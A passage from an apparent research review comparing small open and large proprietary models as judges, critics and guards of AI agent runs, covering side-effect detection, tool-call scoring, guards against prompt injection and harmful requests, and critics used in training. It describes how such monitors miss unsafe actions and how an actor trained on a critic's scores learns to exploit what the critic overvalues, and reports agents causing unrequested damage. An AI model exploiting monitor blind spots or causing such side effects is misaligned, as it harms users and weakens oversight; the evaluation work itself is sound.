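GPT-5.5 identified 56 of the side effects and Qwen 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro, also proprietary, did hardly better than Qwen, and even GPT-5.5 missed or mislabelled three-quarters of the side effects. These figures understate how many bad runs the judges rejected, because they leave out runs with side effects that a judge rejected as misunderstandings.

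Judges can also make the opposite mistake and flag side effects that didn't happen. On AgentRewardBench, GPT-4o mini caught 71% of side effects when it saw the final page as text, but only about one in fourteen of its warnings was correct. None of these judges would be a dependable safeguard for a company that worries mainly about unrequested actions.

### Judges that answer without reasoning

The models tested on AgentHorizon can write out their reasoning before deciding, while decision models such as Jev return only probabilities. Subramanian compared the two kinds of judge on 292 web runs from AgentRewardBench. Each judge received the goal, the agent's actions and shortened reasoning, and a shortened text version of the final page, but no screenshots.

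The counts below follow from the published percentages. The experts considered 92 of the runs successful and 200 failed.

| Judge | Maker | Weights and size | Successes approved | Failures approved | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kev-4B | Jared Palmer | open, 4 billion | 81 | 43 | 0.887 |
| Decider Flash 1.2 | Perplexity | open, 4.5 billion | 69 | 39 | 0.870 |
| Clef-flash | Cloudflare | open, 9 billion | 69 | 31 | 0.870 |
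| Clef | Cloudflare | open, 27 billion | 63 | 21 | 0.906 |
| Decider 1.2 | Perplexity | open, 27 billion | 65 | 19 | 0.921 |
| Jev 1.14 | TypeSafe | proprietary | 49 | 7 | 0.895 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | proprietary | 32 | 4 | 0.874 |
| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | OpenAI | proprietary | 58 | 17 | 0.907 |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | OpenAI | proprietary | 60 | 14 | 0.918 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | proprietary | 50 | 6 | 0.933 |

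Kev-4B, which its developer built on a Qwen model and released on 1 October 2026, has the highest F1 of all the judges at 75.0%. GPT-5.6 with reasoning scores 72.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 67.6%. Kev-4B's lead comes from its threshold. All the judges approved a run when they gave success a probability of at least one half, and at that threshold Kev-4B approves runs more readily than the large models. When Subramanian raised Kev-4B's threshold until its approvals were as reliable as those of GPT-5.6 with reasoning, it approved only 27 of the 92 successful runs, while GPT-5.6 approved 60.

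Measured by AUROC, which does not depend on the threshold, Kev-4B performs about as well as Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-5.6 without reasoning. It scores 0.032 below GPT-5.6 with reasoning and 0.046 below Claude Opus 5.5. Only the gap to Opus is reasonably certain, because the 95% interval for the gap to GPT-5.6 with reasoning barely excludes zero and the intervals aren't adjusted for the study's many comparisons.

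The results for the larger Decider 1.2 are stronger evidence for small open judges. Its AUROC is 0.012 lower than that of Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.032 to +0.007. If a difference of 0.03 is too small to matter to a user, this comes close to showing that the two judges perform equally well.

Size still helps among the small models. Perplexity's 27B model beats its 4.5B model by 0.051, and Cloudflare's 27B model beats its 9B model by 0.036. But Kev-4B scores higher than the 9B Clef-flash, so training matters too.

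Two conditions favoured these models. First, the runs came from agents built on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and other models of their time, and *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* found that judges generally find it harder to tell success from failure when the agent is stronger. Second, the records were short. In a separate test, in which judges chose between two written responses to long inputs, Kev-4B's accuracy fell from 78% at about 4,000 tokens to 59% at about 8,000, while GPT-5.6 without reasoning stayed at 83% or above. Decider 1.2 held up better but reached only 70.8% over all lengths, compared with 81.3% for GPT-5.6. Claude Opus 5.5, also a proprietary model, scored 71.8%, so long inputs did not separate open from proprietary models in general.

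Detecting loops, by contrast, requires only a small model. Kev-4B detected repeated actions with an F1 of 84.9%, compared with 88.6% for GPT-5.6 with reasoning and 89.6% for Opus. But it missed all 19 side effects at the standard threshold, because it never gave one a probability above 0.425.

### Judging sequences of tool calls

A run can also consist entirely of tool calls, without any screens to read. Verma, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *AgentJudgeBench*, had five models plan the calls for 3,808 synthetic business requests, each in an easy, a medium and a hard wording. Six judges then gave each plan 0, 0.5 or 1 for its choice of tools, the structure of their inputs, the order of the calls and how much of the request they covered. A program scored the same four points by comparing the plan with a correct one. A judge's agreement with the program is

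agreement = 100 × average of (1 − |p − j|)

where p is the program's score and j the judge's. Each judge worked both with and without the correct plan in its prompt. The figures below are averages over the five models that wrote the plans:

| Judge | Easy, with correct plan | Easy, without | Hard, with correct plan | Hard, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 86.5 | 89.6 | 80.9 | 77.9 |
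| QwQ-32B | 92.3 | 90.6 | 82.8 | 78.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 91.4 | 90.4 | 82.7 | 78.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 89.8 | 90.7 | 80.2 | 78.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1 | 90.7 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.4 | 91.0 | 80.8 | 79.7 |

The first three judges have open weights. When given the correct plan, the small QwQ-32B agreed with the program more than any proprietary judge did, including GPT-5.4, from early 2026. Comparing two plans is routine work, and the larger models sometimes did it worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed less with the program when it saw the correct plan than when it didn't. The researchers also tested it with a plan meant for a different request, and on medium and hard wordings its agreement was as low as with the correct plan. Seeing any plan, right or wrong, seems to have disrupted its scoring.

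Without the correct plan, as is usual in practice, the six judges are within 2 points of each other on hard requests. Verma and colleagues interpret this as a ceiling that a more capable judge can't overcome. But the judges are just as close on easy requests, and the measure may explain much of the similarity. If a judge gave every plan full marks (j = 1), its agreement would equal the plans' average score. The prompt without the correct plan told judges to give full marks by default, and the researchers acknowledge that this compresses the results.

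With a default of 0.5 instead, average agreement on hard requests rose by at most 1 point for plans by the three strongest models, but by 4.1 and 5.6 points for plans by the two weakest. The instruction had therefore masked some of the judges' ability, at least on poor plans. The near-tie is weak evidence that small judges are as good as large ones, because the test gave better judges little chance to score higher.

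A model trained to judge can still judge some things poorly. Prometheus 2, an open-weight model trained to grade written text, averaged only 60% on hard requests without the correct plan, 18 points below GPT-OSS-20B. Its scores agreed with the other judges' scores barely more often than chance.

### Open models that are not small

The phone benchmark by Wang and colleagues helps separate the effect of openness from that of size, because its open-weight judges, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and GLM-4.6V, are not small. It contains 931 runs by four agents in 68 Android apps, and about half of the runs succeeded. Two to four people labelled each run, and they agreed in 88.4% of comparisons before they resolved their disagreements.

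With a plain prompt and 48 screenshots, Gemini 3 Flash judged 90.9% of the runs correctly and GPT-5-mini 90.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 86.0%, Qwen2.5-VL-72B 85.7% and GLM-4.6V 84.9%. The open models were level with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but about 5 points behind the best proprietary models, a gap of more than three standard errors. The two top models both belong to their makers' cheaper lines, so the most expensive model is not necessarily the best judge.

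The open models' size gave them no advantage over the smaller open judges on AgentHorizon or the web runs, as far as results from different tests can be compared. Qwen2.5-VL-72B dates from early 2025, and a newer model with 27 billion parameters may well be a better judge. GPT-OSS-120B is almost four times larger than QwQ-32B, but in a direct comparison on AgentJudgeBench, their scores differ by less than 1 point in all four columns. However, GPT-OSS-120B agreed most closely with human verdicts in a check of 120 records.

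Wang and colleagues also tested which measure of a judge predicts its usefulness. They combined six judging methods with the five models and had each of the 30 resulting judges rank the agents by success rate. Judges with a higher F1 produced rankings closer to the human ranking, with a correlation of 0.90. Balanced accuracy best predicted how closely a judge's estimated success rates matched the true ones. Precision, which AgentRewardBench uses as its main measure, had no relation to ranking quality. A lenient judge like Qwen 3.6 27B could therefore work well for comparing agents, even though a stricter one would be better for selecting runs to train them on.

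## Detecting unsafe actions

Even the best judges of finished runs missed most unrequested side effects, and once a run is finished it may be impossible to recover a deleted file or recall a message. A guard model is meant to recognize unsafe actions, ideally before they take effect. Small open models trained as guards have beaten proprietary models at this, but mainly on the kinds of danger they were trained to recognize. They can miss almost all dangers of other kinds.

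### Useful but not safe

Suppose a user asks an agent to clear her YouTube history from a browser that also has many other pages in its history. Deleting the whole history would do what she asked, so a critic that only checks for progress would approve it. A guard model checks whether the action is permitted and safe, and should flag the deletion because it also removes records she didn't mention. Opening a weather page, by contrast, would be harmless but wouldn't help with the task.

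The YouTube task comes from *OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026), which presents a benchmark designed to separate these questions. A guard receives the user's request, the current screen and the proposed action, and labels the action "allowed", "unrelated" or "unsafe". An action that is both unrelated and unsafe counts as unsafe.

### A small guard for tool calls

*ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) trained a guard called TS-Guard from Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model with 7 billion parameters. Before a tool call runs, TS-Guard reads the user's request, everything the agent has done and observed so far, the proposed call and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short analysis, then judges whether the request is harmful, whether the call is connected to an attack by a third party, and whether the call is safe, controversial or unsafe.

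The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning on 2,193 labelled steps. Each answer earned a reward of

r = 1 − (number of wrong answers)/3

so a correct safety rating with a mistaken view of the request still earned two-thirds. In their comparisons, rewarding all three answers worked better than rewarding the safety rating alone.

Their benchmark, TS-Bench, has three test parts, which take their tasks from existing benchmarks. In the AgentHarm part, the danger comes from users who ask for something harmful. In the other two, it comes from prompt injection, meaning instructions from a third party that try to divert the agent from the user's task. The ASB part includes many tools whose descriptions are openly malicious, while the AgentDojo part uses ordinary tools such as email. Each cell below gives accuracy, F1 and recall in percent, with unsafe steps as the positives:

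| Guard | AgentHarm (731 steps) | ASB (5,237 steps) | AgentDojo (1,220 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75.2 / 84.8 / 96.2 | 65.8 / 63.0 / 60.1 | 55.7 / 56.6 / 100.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.5 / 58.9 / 45.5 | 59.7 / 38.9 / 26.5 | 79.7 / 72.3 / 92.3 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 81.5 / 86.4 / 81.3 | 54.7 / 24.8 / 15.5 | 74.8 / 33.3 / 21.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 80.6 / 86.3 / 85.0 | 53.5 / 13.6 / 7.6 | 70.6 / 3.2 / 1.7 |
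| TS-Guard | 84.8 / 90.2 / 97.0 | 95.0 / 94.8 / 93.9 | 91.7 / 86.2 / 89.5 |

TS-Guard leads on accuracy and F1 in every part. The only proprietary model it beat was GPT-4o, from 2024, and the size of its lead depends on how one treats the middle rating. The table counts "controversial" as unsafe. In the AgentDojo part, every step is labelled either safe or unsafe, so this choice changes only how the guards' own ratings are read. The published percentages imply the following counts:

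| Guard | Ratings that count as an objection | Misses (of 352 unsafe steps) | False alarms (of 868 safe steps) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | controversial or unsafe | 0 | 540 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o | unsafe only | 3 | 181 | 79.1 |
| TS-Guard | controversial or unsafe | 37 | 64 | 86.2 |
| TS-Guard | unsafe only | 166 | 7 | 68.3 |

If each guard uses its better setting, TS-Guard's lead in F1 shrinks from 30 points to 7. At those settings, GPT-4o has 34 fewer misses than TS-Guard but 117 more false alarms, so it is the better guard if a miss is considered more than about 3.4 times as harmful as a false alarm. On the AgentHarm part, GPT-4o has the higher F1 if "controversial" counts as safe in both the labels and the ratings.

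TS-Guard wins clearly either way only on the ASB part. About 70% of its training steps came from the same source, though from other fields of work such as academic search. Mou and colleagues checked that the test cases were not near-copies of the training cases, but the two sets share a general design. The small critics that find decisive errors also had their largest lead on familiar data.

### Guards built for chat

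Llama-Guard-3-8B and Qwen3Guard-8B were built to moderate conversations. They do well on the AgentHarm part, where a harmful request looks much like a harmful chat message. On the AgentDojo part, Qwen3Guard-8B caught only 6 of the 352 unsafe steps. Its accuracy was still 70.6%, but a guard that approved every step would have scored 71.1%.

A plausible reason is that the text of a dangerous tool call can be harmless. An email with a customer's booking details is fine if the customer asked for it but a data leak if she didn't, so a guard has to compare the call with the request. The text alone gives a model trained to recognize harmful content little evidence of the danger.

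Qwen3-8B, a general model of the same size, caught 92% of these steps, so small size doesn't explain the failure. But Qwen3-8B was given the prompt written for TS-Guard, while the chat guards used their own original prompts, which may be part of the reason they did so badly. Either way, a company can't assume that a guard that works well on chat will protect an agent.

### Ordinary tasks with hidden side effects

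In OSGuard's full tasks, the user's requests are harmless and nobody is attacking the agent, but the agent could do damage while carrying them out. The benchmark has 324 proposed actions with human labels, and tests three proprietary models from late 2025 as prompted guards. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with 79.9% accuracy and a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for the three labels) of 0.80, compared with a macro-F1 of 0.62 for GPT-5.1 and 0.60 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

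Gemini's lead needs some care, because Gemini had also proposed 217 of the 324 actions. The published accuracies imply these numbers of correct labels:

| Guard | Actions proposed by Gemini (217) | Other actions (107) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 181 | 78 |
| GPT-5.1 | 129 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 134 | 61 |

Gemini and GPT-5.1 perform about equally well on actions that Gemini didn't propose. Gemini may be better at inferring the purpose of its own proposals, which the guards weren't given. But the first column also contains nearly all the "unrelated" actions, of which GPT-5.1 recognized only 37%. GPT-5.1's precision and F1 on unsafe actions imply that it caught about 74% of them, compared with 69% for Gemini.

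The hardest actions came from 45 tasks in which Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan had added something to the computer that a careless agent would damage, like the extra history entries in the YouTube example. Gemini correctly labelled 50% of the 58 actions from these tasks, and GPT-5.1 correctly labelled 57%. Labelling every action "allowed" would have scored 53%.

OSGuard shows that proprietary models far newer than GPT-4o are still unreliable when safety depends on the state of the computer. It didn't test any small open guards, so it can't show whether one would do better. TS-Guard's success with tool calls is little evidence of how well it would detect this kind of danger. Some small guards can't be tested on OSGuard as designed because it includes screenshots. The guard described in *AgentDoG* (Hu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), for example, reads only text.

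### Guards that read the whole run

Some risks appear only when several steps are read together. According to *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), the benchmarks TraceSafe and ATBench therefore score complete runs of tool calls, and TraceSafe uses these runs to evaluate existing guards.

ATBench comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also developed the guards described in *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026). The guards have between 0.8 and 8 billion parameters and were trained on only about 1,000 examples, with explanations written by GPT-5.4, a proprietary model from early 2026. The best guard, with 4 billion parameters, judged 78.4% of ATBench's 1,000 runs correctly, compared with 73.7% for GPT-5.4 and 76.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. Its base model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 45.9% before this training.

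The guard's lead over GPT-5.4 is about 2.5 standard errors, assuming the two sets of verdicts are independent, but its lead over Gemini 3 Flash could be due to chance. The laboratory also built its training runs with an expanded version of the method behind ATBench. On R-Judge, a benchmark from other researchers, the guard scored 90.4%, below GPT-5.4's 93.3% and well below Gemini 3.1 Pro's 97.3%. Its advantage over proprietary models therefore also seems to depend on test data that resembles its training data.

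### What the agent failed to do

An agent can also cause harm by leaving something undone. Suppose it decrypts a backup of customer invoices to repair them and never deletes the readable copy. Every action was permitted, but other users of the machine can now read the invoices. In *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call such a missing action an unfulfilled obligation.

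One study found that working code written by agents often violates security requirements. Among runs by the open-weight GLM-5.3 that produced working code, 57% left a security obligation unfulfilled and 30% contained a forbidden action. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from mid-2026, labeled the runs, so the exact shares are uncertain.

The benchmark has 120 coding and terminal runs with a total of 339 unfulfilled obligations, and 120 runs with none. The models had to list each run's unfulfilled obligations. In the table, which gives all figures as percentages, an exact list contains all of them and nothing else.

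| Guard | Weights and size | Obligations found | Exact lists | Clean runs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | proprietary | 49.0 | 9.2 | 79.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | proprietary | 47.8 | 9.2 | 80.0 |
| Kimi K3 | open, large | 31.0 | 7.5 | 92.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | open, 27 billion | 20.9 | 1.7 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | open, 8 billion | 15.3 | 0.8 | 73.3 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | open, 8 billion | 5.6 | 0.8 | 83.3 |
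| AgentDoG 1.5 | open, 4 billion | 1.8 | 0.0 | 82.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, trained | open, 4 billion | 43.7 | 12.5 | 84.2 |
| ObligationGuard (Qwen3-8B, trained) | open, 8 billion | 57.5 | 21.7 | 89.2 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained | open, 14 billion | 62.5 | 25.8 | 90.8 |

Without training for this task, the small models performed far worse than the proprietary ones. After training, the 8-billion-parameter model found more obligations than Claude Opus 4.8 and raised fewer false alarms. AgentDoG 1.5 found only 6 of the 339 obligations, despite doing well on ATBench, because it was trained to detect forbidden actions and these runs mostly require finding obligations.

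The training data explains how a small model could outperform much larger ones. GPT-5.6 Sol produced 40,000 examples by planning a task, choosing which obligations to leave unfulfilled, and then writing a run to match. The labels came from the plan, so the model never had to find an obligation in a run in order to label it. OS-Oracle had the same advantage because its mistakes were also invented.

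GPT-5.6 Sol also drafted the benchmark's labels, which two engineers then corrected, and judged whether each model's answers matched them. A guard trained on GPT-5.6 Sol's examples may have learned its particular criteria for what counts as an obligation. However, GPT-5.6 Sol itself found fewer than half of the obligations on the benchmark, so those criteria alone were not enough to do well.

Feng and colleagues also tested the guards on a live agent, Qwen3.8-27B, with 186 programming tasks. When the agent first tried to finish, it received a guard's advice on what was still missing. The agent produced working and secure code for 12 tasks without advice, 23 with advice from Claude Opus 4.8 and 28 with advice from ObligationGuard. The five-task difference between the two guards could easily be due to chance. ObligationGuard's benefit over no advice is much more certain, because 17 tasks became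 secure and only one stopped being so.

### When a guard can block

If a guard can stop an action, each of its errors has a direct cost. Let q be the probability that an action is unsafe, M the harm if it goes ahead and is unsafe, and F the cost of blocking it if it is safe. Blocking is worthwhile when qM > (1 − q)F, which means

q > F/(M + F)

If a wrong cancellation costs an airline $300 and an unnecessary pause for an employee's approval costs $5, the guard should block a cancellation whenever the probability that it is wrong exceeds 1.6%. When the agent can easily undo an action, a mistake costs little and the guard should rarely interfere. Using the same threshold for every action is therefore a poor choice, even for an accurate guard.

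False alarms also add up over a run. TS-Guard flagged 7.4% of the safe steps in the AgentDojo part as unsafe. If its errors were independent, it would raise at least one false alarm in about a third of runs with five safe steps. If 1 in 1,000 actions were unsafe and the error rates stayed the same, TS-Guard would raise about 80 false alarms for every unsafe action it caught.

How much this matters depends on what happens after an objection. Mou and colleagues compared ending the run with giving the agent TS-Guard's analysis and letting it continue. They tested both on AgentDojo tasks under attack, with GPT-4o as the agent:

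| Response to an objection | User's task completed | Attacker's task completed |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 26.9% | 56.2% |
| End the run | 20.8% | 1.0% |
| Give feedback and continue | 42.8% | 1.2% |

Ending the run leaves the user's legitimate request unfinished, even when the guard is right. Giving the agent feedback instead was almost as safe and let it complete twice as many of the users' tasks. The two set-ups also differ in other ways, but a company that judged TS-Guard only by how many attacks it stopped would miss the difference in completed tasks.

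Feedback also limits the harm from false alarms in ordinary office work. In *Guardian Agent Bench*, Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 580 tasks such as managing calendars and answering customers. Their guard checks each tool call for wrong arguments, skipped steps and unnecessary calls. If it objects, the agent can revise, and the guard blocks the call and alerts a person only after repeated failures. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, the guard turned 30 of 151 failures into successes and 2 of 429 successes into failures. The second figure doesn't count false alarms that the agent recovered from, so the guard may have raised many more than two.

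Every guard in this study ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results can't show whether a small model would do as well. The same model also scored the results, which could bias the scores towards guards that use similar criteria. The benefit ranged from 2.8 points when the agent was the proprietary GPT-5.2 Pro to 7.7 points when it was the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2.

Feedback helps only if the guard notices the danger. On OSGuard's 45 altered tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the agent completed 28 safely and caused damage in the other 17. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan then added Gemini 3 Pro Preview as a guard and let the agent revise a blocked action twice before the run ended. Damage still occurred in 15 tasks. One harmful run became safe, and two other runs, one harmful and one safe without the guard, ended before the agent completed the task.

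## What makes a critic effective apart from its size

Gemini 3 Pro Preview, one of the strongest models of late 2025, prevented almost none of the damage in OSGuard's altered tasks, so capability alone doesn't make a good critic. Results also depend on what evidence the critic gets, what criteria it applies, whether it knows the correct answer, and how readily it interferes. Changing one of these can affect results more than changing the model. Small critics seem to benefit most when the evidence is selected for them and when they interfere only in difficult cases, while being free to search for evidence mainly helps large critics.

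### Evidence that a screenshot doesn't show

Suppose a user asks an agent to put "alpha" and "beta" into two neighbouring cells of a spreadsheet, and the agent types both words into one cell. The sheet looks about right in a screenshot with thin grid lines, but a program that opens the file finds the second cell empty.

Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenComputer*, measured how much this kind of access helps. Their benchmark has 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, each with a program that reads the relevant files, databases or settings after the run. People and a language model also judged 120 finished runs. The programs agreed with the people on 113 of these runs, and the language model agreed with the people on 95, a difference of about 3.5 standard errors if the programs' and the model's mistakes were independent.

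The model read the agent's log, picked the steps most likely to matter for each item on a checklist, and could open more screenshots if the first ones were inconclusive. It agreed with the people on 92.2% of the items, compared with 97.3% for the programs. But a run succeeds only if it satisfies every item, and the benchmark's tasks have about seven items on average, so even a modest error rate per item made a fifth of the model's verdicts on whole runs wrong.

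The comparison favours the programs in two ways. Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks that a program couldn't fully check, such as those where someone has to see whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right boxes. They had also repaired the programs, which before then agreed with the people 85.2% of the time, only about 6 points more often than the model did.

A language model helped find the faults by judging 450 practice runs, and the system investigated every run where the model's verdict differed from the program's. The program was at fault in 76 runs, and automatic repair fixed 68 of these. In one case, the photo application darktable kept its tags in a different database file from the one the program was reading, so the program reported that four correct results were missing.

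Wei and colleagues don't name the model that acted as judge, so the result can't show how well a current model would do. But no model can reliably detect an empty cell that the screenshot doesn't show. A company could run the program first and pass its output to the critic. If the output shows that the second cell is empty, a small model should be able to reject the run.

### Who chooses the evidence

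On the harder part of AgentHorizon, giving the models tools to open selected parts of a run raised GPT-5.5's balanced accuracy by 12.3 points and lowered Qwen 3.6 27B's by 7.2. Qwen was 9 points ahead without the tools and 10.5 behind with them, so which of the two judges better depends on how they receive the evidence.

Usage figures from Lù and colleagues suggest why. In runs that typically had more than 100 steps, GPT-5.5 made 18.6 tool calls and opened 11.9 screenshots on average, while Qwen made 8.1 calls and opened 6. Gemma 4 31B, which scored below chance with tools, opened one screenshot on average, the minimum specified in the prompt. Without tools, Qwen received every screenshot, reduced in size and combined four to an image, and it judged better than when it chose about six to view in sharper detail.

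Opening more screenshots isn't enough, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened 30 per run and scored almost the same with tools as without.

Lù and colleagues also caution that adding tools changes the whole harness, the software that runs the model, selects its input and manages its memory. With the same prompt, Qwen scored 71.6% in OpenAI's Codex, 70.4% in OpenCode and 51.2% in OpenHands. A company that tried Qwen only in OpenHands would conclude that the model can't judge these runs.

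### Criteria written before the judge sees the run

In one test, an agent had to find a live music event in Nashville and then look up songs by one of the performers. An early version of an automatic judge gave the run 5 out of 9 points and marked it as a failure. It had deducted points for a missing ticket price and missing links, which the task hadn't asked for. With criteria based strictly on the request, the same run scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

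The example comes from Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, who built a judge called the Universal Verifier at Microsoft Research. It works in four stages:

1. A model writes the criteria from the request alone. If it saw the run first, it would tend to write criteria that fit what the agent did.
2. It rates how relevant each screenshot is to each criterion, and keeps the most relevant ones for each.
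3. It scores the criteria once from the agent's log and again with the screenshots, which exposes claims that the screenshots contradict.
4. It looks for side effects that nobody requested, then decides whether the user would consider the task done.

The judge also scores each criterion independently, so it doesn't deduct points for the same early mistake more than once. For example, one agent had to find which member of two pop groups has the longest surname and report his net worth. It chose Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. The judge deducted points for the wrong choice, but not for then looking up Timberlake's net worth.

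The table gives agreement with human verdicts on 140 web runs, measured by Cohen's kappa, for this design and two earlier ones:

| Design | With GPT-4o | With o4-mini | With GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 0.31 | – | 0.43 |
| WebJudge | – | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Universal Verifier | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.64–0.68 |

GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and o4-mini are all proprietary OpenAI models. GPT-4o (May 2024) agreed with people better in the new design than GPT-5.2 (December 2025) did in either of the old designs. In WebJudge, GPT-5.2 also did worse than o4-mini, because it rejected more than half of the successful runs.

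To isolate the effect of the criteria, Rosset and colleagues had several models apply criteria written by GPT-5.2. The kappa of o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, rose from 0.59 to 0.66, close to GPT-5.2's own result. GPT-4o gained only 0.01, and the larger reasoning model o3 stayed at 0.72. A small judge may benefit from a large model's criteria, but o4-mini's gain amounts to about six runs and could be due to chance. The study did not test any open-weight judges. Having a large model write the criteria for each kind of task and a small open model apply them would be worth trying.

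The table probably makes the new design look better than it is, because its author developed it over 32 rounds of experiments on the same 140 runs. On a second set of 106 runs, the Universal Verifier's kappa was 0.58, and the best of the older designs reached 0.36. But the annotators had already read the Universal Verifier's verdict and reasoning when they gave these labels. Against the labels they gave before reading them, its kappa was 0.39, while two annotators agreed with each other at 0.57. The paper's claim that the Universal Verifier agrees with people as often as they agree with each other holds only for the labels given after reading its output.

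Of the 34 verdicts on success that annotators changed after reading the reasoning, 31 went from success to failure. Some of these changes were clearly right. One annotator had approved a run that was supposed to find the cheapest used Porsche of a certain kind, then noticed a cheaper one in the agent's search results. Other annotators may just have deferred to the judge.

### Learning criteria from real work

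Criteria can also help to train a small critic when hardly anyone has recorded whether the agent succeeded. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, faced this problem at OpenHands, which makes a coding agent as well as the harness of that name. They had about 150,000 pieces of real work, each running from a user's request to the point where the agent declared itself finished. For only 4% of them could they measure code survival:

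survival = (the agent's lines that remain in the final merged code) / (all lines the agent wrote)

So that the critic could also learn from the other 96%, o3 labeled every piece of work for 24 features, such as a misunderstood request, too little testing, or frustration in the user's next message. The critic, based on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-4B, learned to predict these features for all pieces, and survival for those where it was known.

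The researchers then had critics choose among eight attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task, four by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four by Claude Opus 4.5. The table covers the 148 tasks on which some attempts succeeded and others failed.

| How the attempt was chosen | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| At random | 57.9% |
| Critic trained only on benchmark runs | 45.6% |
| Critic trained on survival, without the features | 63.6% |
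| Critic trained on survival and the features | 73.8% |

Much of the best critic's 15.9-point gain over random choice may come from telling the two agents apart. When it chose among four attempts by the same agent, it gained only 3.9 points for Sonnet and 2.6 for Opus. The 148 tasks include any that one agent always solved and the other never did, and on those a critic can pick a successful attempt just by preferring the better agent. If one agent solved 10 percentage points more of the benchmark's 500 tasks than the other, a company could score about 75% on these 148 without a critic by always taking that agent's attempts.

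The results on real work are also less clear than they first appear. OpenHands' announcement, *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026), reports an AUROC of 0.69 for the critic trained on survival and 0.58 for one trained on whether a project accepted the code, and concludes that survival is the better signal. But both critics had also learned the 24 features. Without them, the AUROCs were 0.65 and 0.64, so the features helped the first critic and hurt the second.

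The best-supported finding is that benchmark runs alone were poor training data. A critic trained only on them predicted survival with an AUROC of 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. Neither this test nor the one on SWE-bench compared the small critic with a proprietary one.

### Errors that point the same way

The benchmark-trained critic did worse than random choice on SWE-bench too, by 12.3 points or about three standard errors. It scored 49.2% when choosing from two attempts, 44.2% from four and 45.6% from eight. A critic whose choices were unrelated to correctness would match random choice on average, however many attempts it chose from, so this one must have favored some feature that is more common in failed attempts.

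Another version of the critic, which Wang and colleagues trained to predict the exact share of surviving code, shows what such a preference can look like. It did slightly better than chance among attempts by Sonnet alone (by 1.8 points) and by Opus alone (by 0.4), but 12.3 points worse than chance among all eight attempts by both agents. Apparently, it consistently favoured the wrong agent when comparing the two.

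Consistent errors do more harm than scattered ones because they don't cancel out. When a critic overvalues some trait, each additional attempt by the actor makes it more likely that at least one has the trait, and the critic will choose it. The Universal Verifier can take a majority vote over repeated verdicts, which removes some scattered errors, but if the model misreads a rule every time, the majority verdict will repeat the mistake. If the critic's scores serve as training rewards, the actor will learn to produce whatever the critic overvalues.

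Suppose a critic that reviews single actions wrongly objects to 2% of an airline agent's actions. If these objections are scattered, most of them cause only one unnecessary revision. If they all concern cabin changes on basic economy tickets, which the policy allows, every customer who asks for one may be refused. The false alarm rate is the same in both cases, so a company should also check what a critic's errors have in common. A critic that shares the actor's blind spots is a special case, because it misses the errors they cause.

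Training on the 24 features may have reduced this problem. The critic that learned only from survival did 7 points better than chance on Sonnet's attempts and 8.1 points worse than chance on Opus's. The critic that was also trained on the features did better than chance on both.

### Knowing the correct answer

A critic's job is much easier if it knows the correct answer. *CriticSearch* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses this to train agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia. After each run, a critic reads the whole run and the correct answer, then labels every search good or bad. The critic is a Qwen2.5 model with 3 or 7 billion parameters and no further training, the same size as the agent it helps to train.

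The labels tell the training method which parts of a run deserve credit. For turn t of run i, the signal is

Aᵢₜ = α · gᵢₜ/(Gᵢ + ε) + (1 − α) · Rᵢ

Here gᵢₜ is 1 for a good turn and 0 for a bad one, Gᵢ is the number of good turns in the run, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Rᵢ measures how the run's result compares with other attempts at the same question, and α sets the balance between the two parts. If two of four searches were good, each good search gets half the credit in the first part, even if the final answer was wrong.

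Averaged over four sets of questions, the 3-billion-parameter actor gave exactly the right answer 34.3% of the time, compared with 19.4% for the same base model trained with Search-R1, an earlier method that relies on the final result. The 7-billion-parameter actor reached 38.4%, compared with 35.5% with Search-R1. An untrained small critic can therefore be useful in training, at least when it has the answer. If the answer is a city, for example, the critic only has to judge whether a search brought the agent closer to that city.

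*Bridging the Capability Gap* (Zhu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives its critic even more help. In its method, MOAT, one model divides a task into subgoals and a second turns these into tool calls. The critic sees the correct calls, decides whether the second model's calls would also complete the task, and corrects them if not. This still takes some judgement, since different calls can lead to the same result, but having the correct calls to work from removes much of the difficulty of giving advice.

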